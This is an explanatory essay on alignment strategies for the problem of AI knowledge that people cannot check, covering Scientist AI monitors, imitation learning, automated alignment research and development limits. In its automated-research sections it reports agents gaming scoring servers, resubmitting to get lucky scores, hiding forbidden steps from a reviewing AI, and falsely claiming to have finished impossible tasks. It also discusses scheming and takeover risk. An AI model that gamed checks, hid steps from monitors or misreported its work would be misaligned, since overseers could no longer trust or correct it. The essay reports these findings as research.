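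Cryptographers have met a similar problem. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by timing a computer as it used them. The mathematics of the codes was sound, but it didn't describe how long the calculations took. Cryptographers have since learned to include some of these leaks in their definitions of security. RESI, a new nonprofit, wants to bring this approach to AI. Its *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* says testing can't show that important kinds of problems are absent, and proposes precise definitions of safety, mechanisms with guarantees, and research on whether the guarantees survive when people combine the mechanisms. RESI describes these as goals and doesn't yet have such mechanisms for superintelligent systems.

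How much ability an AI loses under this approach depends on its job. An AI that balances a power grid within proven limits may lose very little, but one that negotiates treaties could do almost nothing, because nobody can model a negotiation mathematically with enough accuracy to prove much. The approach is therefore most useful for machines with a few well-understood controls, while broadly superhuman AI is useful partly because it isn't limited to operating such machines.

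### Copying how people think

An AI that imitated a trustworthy person closely enough would do only what that person might do. It could have learned a lot about how she thinks, but it wouldn't use knowledge she lacked to pursue its own goals, so people wouldn't need to extract that knowledge.

Yudkowsky's objection to amplification was that a rough copy can pass for human and still be dangerous. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, has a partial answer. Their imitator keeps several plausible models of the person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and it asks the person for help with whatever probability is left over. Suppose the imitator has to decide whether to open a valve:

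| | Open | Close | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A of the person | 70% | 30% | |
| Model B of the person | 60% | 40% | |
| The imitator | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If one model predicts that the person will do something terrible and another assigns this zero probability, the imitator won't do it. As long as the imitator considers an accurate model of the person, something she would be very unlikely to do remains unlikely when it acts in her place. It also asks for help less and less often as it learns. But in its general form, the method needs far more computation than anyone could provide, and it assumes that one of the models is correct.

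An imitator might also copy what people do while reasoning in a very different way. Some researchers have therefore tried to train AIs on thoughts as well as actions. In 2021, MIRI offered more than $1 million in prizes for long interactive stories whose writers recorded the reasoning behind each passage. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune trained an agent in a simple grid world on examples that paired each action with a sentence explaining it. The agent learned faster than one trained on the actions alone. It also stated its plan before acting, so the researchers could stop it whenever it stated a plan they had ruled out, which prevented nearly all of the unsafe actions they tested for.

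The thoughts in that experiment came from a program that could already solve the tasks. Real people can write down only some of what goes through their minds, so an AI trained on their written thoughts would have to fill in the rest, and that part would be just as hard to inspect as before. A detailed simulation of a human brain might solve this, but nobody can make one.

Imitation also limits what an AI can do, because an AI that imitates people can't reliably go beyond what people could work out. It could still work faster than a person, without getting tired, and run as a thousand copies, which might be enough to do a great deal of valuable research. But if it discovered things in a way no person would, it would no longer be imitating people, and they would lose their reason to trust it.

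### An AI with no reason to lie

Bengio wants an AI that can know more than people and still tell them the truth. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he looked for the causes of incidents such as the hacking by OpenAI's agents that summer. He and his colleagues had already proposed an alternative to such agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI because it tries to explain the world and has no goals to achieve in it.

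Scientist AI has one part that comes up with theories to explain the data it has seen, and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It doesn't commit itself to the theory that seems best. It averages over all of them, giving each one a weight according to how well it explains the data and how simple it is:

Pr(answer | data) = Σ Pr(answer | theory) × Pr(theory | data).

This makes it cautious. Suppose someone wants to know whether a plan will cause serious harm. One theory, with a weight of 95%, puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. Another, with a weight of 5%, puts it at 40%. The average is

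0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 2.1%.

If people reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of harm, they will reject this one, although they would have accepted it if they had considered only the likelier theory.

Bengio hopes to use such a system both for research and as a guard that blocks dangerous actions by ordinary AI agents. His nonprofit, LawZero, launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (July 2026) reported that LawZero had produced a formal safety case for a system of this kind that would monitor other models. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany will give LawZero up to $300 million to speed up the work. But LawZero has not yet shown that the design can compete with the most capable agents.

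The 2026 impossibility theorem is a good test of whether removing an AI's motives helps. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, and they name Scientist AI as an example. In their formal setting, an "agent" is anything that gives an answer for each set of circumstances, and it doesn't have to want anything. The human simulator doesn't need a motive either, since it gives people's beliefs as its answers because that rule fits its training, much as a thermometer above a radiator gives the wrong temperature for the room because of where it is.

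An AI with no reason to lie may still fail to tell people what it knows. For example, a simulator with no goals would still tell the SmartVault's owners that a perfect fake was the real diamond. Removing an AI's motives removes an important danger, because the AI will not pick its false answers to help it gain power, and this could matter a lot in practice.

The theorem concerns training that is indifferent between an honest system and a simulator. Bengio and his colleagues are trying to build training that favours the honest system, so the theorem doesn't show that Scientist AI must fail in this way. Their best defence is the assumption in their 2026 paper that when many sources agree, training will favour the truth as the explanation for their agreement.

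How well this works depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose ten people report that a bridge has closed, with the following invented numbers. There is a 1% chance that a bridge is closed on a given day, and each person reports a closure 90% of the time if it happened. If the bridge is open, each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting it closed. The two explanations have these probabilities:

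- The bridge is closed: 0.01 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0035
- It is open and all ten made separate mistakes: 0.99 × 0.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−13</sup>

The truth is more than 30 billion times as likely. But suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a false rumour that each person would repeat 90% of the time. The probability that the bridge is open and everyone is repeating the rumour is about 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.00035. The truth is now only about ten times as likely as the rumour.

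An honest predictor could report this uncertainty. The problem is harder when all the sources always depend on the same instrument, as everyone who writes about the diamond depends on the camera. "The diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" then explain equally well what people write. The system might label either claim "true", and more text from the same sources would not help. Other data might help, since a system that understands cameras and thieves has reason to treat the two claims as different. Whether that is enough for the system to keep labeling the right claim "true" is an empirical question. Bengio and his colleagues claim only a partial answer to the ELK problem.

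This design also limits what the AI can do, since a system that only answers questions can't replace an agent. A system used as a guard must be capable enough to foresee the harm an agent might do. If the agent has learned a trick with transistors that the guard hasn't, the guard may wrongly estimate that the plan is probably safe, even if it reports its estimate honestly. So developers would have to keep improving the guard along with the agents. People could also turn the guard into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve some goal and then carrying out its answer.

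### How the strongest systems of 2026 are built

The leading companies still build AI the way Flint objected to. They train a very large network to predict text, use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks, and then let it act as an agent with tools. Each alternative would require them to give up a different part of this process.

| Design | What companies would have to change | What they would lose |
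|---|---|---|
| Designed system | Write out the AI's reasoning instead of searching for it | Skills that nobody knows how to program |
| Microscope AI | Stop letting the network act | Speed, and knowledge too complicated for people to use |
| Formal world models | Allow only actions with a proof of safety | Work in settings that nobody can model |
| Imitation of thinking | Stop training on results | Skills that no person has |
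| Scientist AI | Stop rewarding results, and separate facts from what people say | The ability to act, except through a separate agent |

Current training is only partly imitation. Companies begin by training models on human writing, and the models often reason in words before they answer. But the reinforcement learning that follows rewards any reasoning that leads to a good score, whether or not a person would think that way. Companies use it because it takes models beyond what they can learn from examples, and abandoning it would mean losing much of the recent progress.

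Companies could adopt some of these ideas without replacing their models. A guard like Bengio's could monitor an existing agent, a hospital could study an existing network, and a grid operator could put proven limits around an AI that it doesn't understand. These measures would make some uses of AI safer, but the AI would still have knowledge that people couldn't access.

Christiano remarked in 2020 that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that is still true. His reason for hope has become more realistic, though, because AIs can now do much of the designing. The agents that wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could perhaps write explicit programs to replace parts of a trained network. But a program can be explicit without being understandable, and nobody could read one as long as that proof. The AI might also choose the program's structure for reasons it couldn't explain.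 People would then need a proof that the program was safe, or an honest answer from the AI that designed it.

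## Using weaker AI and slower progress to gain time

AIs that can design programs can also do research on alignment. Many researchers hope that AIs will solve the problem of inaccessible knowledge before anyone needs the solution. This was the second reason for optimism that Christiano and colleagues heard in 2021. People can hold this view even if they think ELK is hard, as long as they believe AI will become useful enough to solve it before becoming too capable for people to supervise.

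### The plan in steps

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a version of this plan in order to criticise it. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The plan goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build AIs that can write code, run experiments and design tests for alignment research. They confirm that these AIs aren't scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of their own.
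2. People and these AIs study the next generation and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the risk is low enough, developers deploy it.
3. The new generation helps to assess the one after it, and AIs do a larger share of the research each time.
4. Once AIs are better than people at every part of the research, people hand it over to them.

If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, it may be able to do the research needed to make the next one safe. People would then never have to supervise a superintelligence themselves.

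For this to work, AI has to be able to solve the problem before it can fool the people overseeing it, and the period in between has to be long enough to do the work. Mistakes can also add up. If each handover has a 5% chance of going wrong unnoticed (an invented figure) and the handovers are independent, the chance that at least one of ten goes wrong unnoticed is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

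### Judging research that people could not have done

Bowkis and colleagues worry that AIs with no hidden goals will produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong, even if the AIs don't sabotage the research.

Researchers can easily check whether a program runs, but they will find it much harder to judge how well the results of an honesty test on today's model apply to a more capable one. Experts may all make the same mistake. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. They could correct this error because they kept testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because they might discover their mistake only after developers have deployed a dangerous AI.

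Inaccessible knowledge is a problem here too. If developers reward an AI for research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The AI may have noticed a hole in its own argument, but training gives it no reason to mention one that nobody else would find. Reviewers can check a flaw the AI points out, but they can't easily check its assurance that there are no others. They need an honest answer to "is this safety argument sound?", just as the SmartVault's owners need one about the diamond. A solution for superintelligence might also rely on concepts people lack, or on patterns an AI has learned from huge amounts of data.

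Even a set of correct studies can lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppose there is an even chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten studies all clear it. Each study would always clear a safe AI and would clear a scheming one a fifth of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten million. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory and would clear any AI. The chance of scheming is then

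0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%.

Research by AIs may be especially prone to this, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share its blind spots.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AIs for this work. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that their skill carries over, or they could use methods such as debate. These same methods may fail to bring out what a very capable AI knows, but the plan isn't circular because they only have to work on the first few generations, which have less knowledge that people can't check.

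According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, John Wentworth thinks the most likely path to disaster is AI "slop", work that looks good but isn't, rather than scheming. There are already signs of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models wrote convincing but false mathematical proofs, and report that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time. People can catch this kind of lie by running the code, but they have no equivalent test for a research programme.

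### What AIs have done so far

In 2026, AIs did very well at alignment research that a computer can score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's flawed labels, which Burns and others at OpenAI had studied in 2023. As in 2023, the score was the share recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

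One of the agents' methods scored 0.93 and built on contrast-consistent search, the technique for finding a model's beliefs without labeled answers. So AIs are already working on problems close to ELK.

A separate server scored the agents' predictions against labels the agents couldn't see. Some agents worked out right answers anyway by changing their answer to a single question and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test, and 0.97 is probably too high. The best method did carry over to mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by only half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect they didn't apply it well.

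Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise a score based on three to five tests:

score = (*c*<sub>1</sub> × *c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *c<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

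Each *c* is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closed on one test. A method with shares of 80%, 80% and 10% scores 40%, while their ordinary average is 57%, so an agent can't get a high score by doing well on only some of the tests.

The paper's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports best scores ranging from 26% for giving in to users to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen. On all seven behaviours for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents typically tried about 150 methods and kept the best.

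One of the experiments closely resembles a step in the bootstrapping plan. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. They measured the results with Petri, an automated audit from 2025 that places a model in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best set of 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the safety gap. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training had closed 72%.

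This is impressive because a weaker model made a stronger one behave considerably better. But the audit looked only for the ten behaviours the researchers had already identified. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of the harder work they left out. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Agents mostly resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to hide forbidden steps from the AI that reviewed their plans.

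AIs have done worse when nobody gave them a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents settled on a direction before they had enough evidence for it, and tested their ideas on small artificial datasets or hand-picked examples. Human experts firmly rejected the papers. In their own reviews, the agents mostly gave the papers a "weak reject", so they kept making small revisions when they needed a different approach.

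In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because there is no verifiable sign of progress. He also thinks anyone who automated it well would be nearly done, because the AIs could then work out how to automate the rest and how far to trust the results.

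AIs are getting better at this kind of reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, asked models to rate 1,461 arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, then compared the ratings with those of experts. This counts for 60% of their index, and tests of consistency and decision theory count for 20% each. Experts don't fully agree with one another, so even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on the arguments. The highest realistic score is therefore

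0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off.

If this continues, AIs may soon judge such arguments about as well as the experts do. However, a model could score well on the main part of the index by predicting what experts will say. The index can't show whether an AI would recognise a good argument that the experts would reject, or tell them about a flaw they had all missed.

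The strongest support for the plan is that people can still follow what the AIs produce. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with ideas themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward AIs only for results, and suggest training AIs to keep their work understandable.

### What Christiano's estimates imply

Christiano's 2026 estimates support this hope, even though he is the person who described the problem. He gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which leaves a 70–80% chance that they don't. If they don't, people could build broadly superhuman AIs without first solving the problem of inaccessible knowledge, and then ask those AIs to solve it.

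Developers may apply workable methods badly, so this doesn't imply a 70–80% chance of safety. Christiano says his overall probability of an AI takeover is similar to the 20–30% figure, but that this is partly a coincidence, because people could also find a new approach in time if the current methods break down.

He thinks the current methods could all fail at about the same time. Attempts to influence what models learn from training could fail if every very capable model ends up doing whatever training rewards. Monitoring and containment could fail once people can't recognise a harmful action even when an AI points it out. Better tests could reveal that a model is misaligned without giving anyone a way to fix it. He also worries that people may not be able to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm. They would then face the problem of inaccessible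 knowledge again when they most need an answer.

If the methods broke down, Christiano thinks people could probably delay more dangerous AI by months or years, but not decades. He considers a delay of four years less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He expects this period to be chaotic, with the few people who understand the situation busy dealing with immediate threats. AIs would speed up a lot of work, but their conceptual research might still be slop. Even very good AIs might struggle to divide up the work and finish it in a few months. People would also need time to understand any solution in an unfamiliar field before they could trust it.

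For these reasons, Christiano wants people to do much of the thinking now, and he is betting on ARC's attempt to explain networks. He doesn't expect people to learn much from watching the methods fail. A model that hacks a website to get a reward and one that tries to take over a government may differ mainly in how capable they are. So a 20–30% chance of needing another approach is a good reason to prepare one, even though it probably won't be needed.

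His warnings in November 2026 make the timing look worse. In a lecture that Wells reports, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AIs with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

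If he is right about the speed, the period in which AIs can help and people can still check their work may last only months. The bootstrapping plan would need several generations of AI to complete careful research in that time. Slower development would help the plan because people could do more with each generation before the next one arrived.

### Holding back the competition

Slower development might also remove the competitive pressure that makes inaccessible knowledge dangerous. The argument assumes that people who act only on what they can check will lose ground to AIs that use everything they know, which happens only if someone lets those AIs compete.

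Kosoy's protected period, in which people use aligned superhuman AIs to set up defences before any dangerous ones are running, could replace part of a solution. The aligned AIs wouldn't have to match the most capable AI anyone could build, so developers could use safety methods that are too slow or limiting for open competition. An AI that proposed only plans people could check might be good enough.

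But developers would still need a way to make those superhuman AIs safe. They would also have to judge whether the defences would hold against later AIs, even though aligned AIs might design defences that people couldn't evaluate. Permanent defences would remove the need for a competitive solution, and defences that lasted only ten years would give people ten more years to find one.

The halt that MIRI now calls for would only postpone the need for a solution. People could use the time to continue research with existing AIs, and if those AIs were still weak enough to check, people would have years instead of months to finish the work. However, if current AIs can't do good conceptual research, a halt would stop developers from building ones that can, and people would have to do most of that research themselves.

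A halt would also have to hold in every country that could build dangerous AI. Christiano doubts that people could keep up even a four-year delay, and four years might be far too short. MIRI's researchers worked on alignment theory for much longer without solving alignment, although they were few and had no capable AIs to help them.

In late 2026, the leading companies began to propose limits of their own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want AI labs to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman thinks the limits could rise as people become more confident in the safety measures and more capable themselves.

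Limiting how capable AI can be suits this problem well, because an AI only slightly more capable than people probably knows fewer things that they can't check. But it mostly postpones the need for a solution. To raise the limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards will work on an AI more capable than any it has tested. If the safeguards depend on people understanding what the AI is doing, the company will eventually have to solve the problem or stop raising the limit.

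OpenAI's statement goes further. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In that case, honest answers from an AI might not be enough to justify removing the limits.

The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone might push labs to use more reinforcement learning. That could worsen the problem of inaccessible knowledge, because reinforcement learning seems to have moved o3 towards producing what the grader rewards.

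Capping an AI on any single measure of ability would not directly limit what it knows that people don't. AlphaZero can't write a sentence, but grandmasters have learned new chess concepts from it. An AI could stay below a cap on general ability and still know a way of using transistors that no person knows.

Anthropic has so far concentrated on slowing down. The day OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Anthropic can make these delays without waiting for its competitors to agree, but the delays are short and only postpone the problem. Two weeks is enough to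 run more tests on a model, but probably not to develop a new way of finding out what it knows.

Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Nobody would need a solution if every developer permanently kept its AIs too weak to gain important knowledge that people couldn't check. But that limit would probably also rule out broadly superhuman AI.
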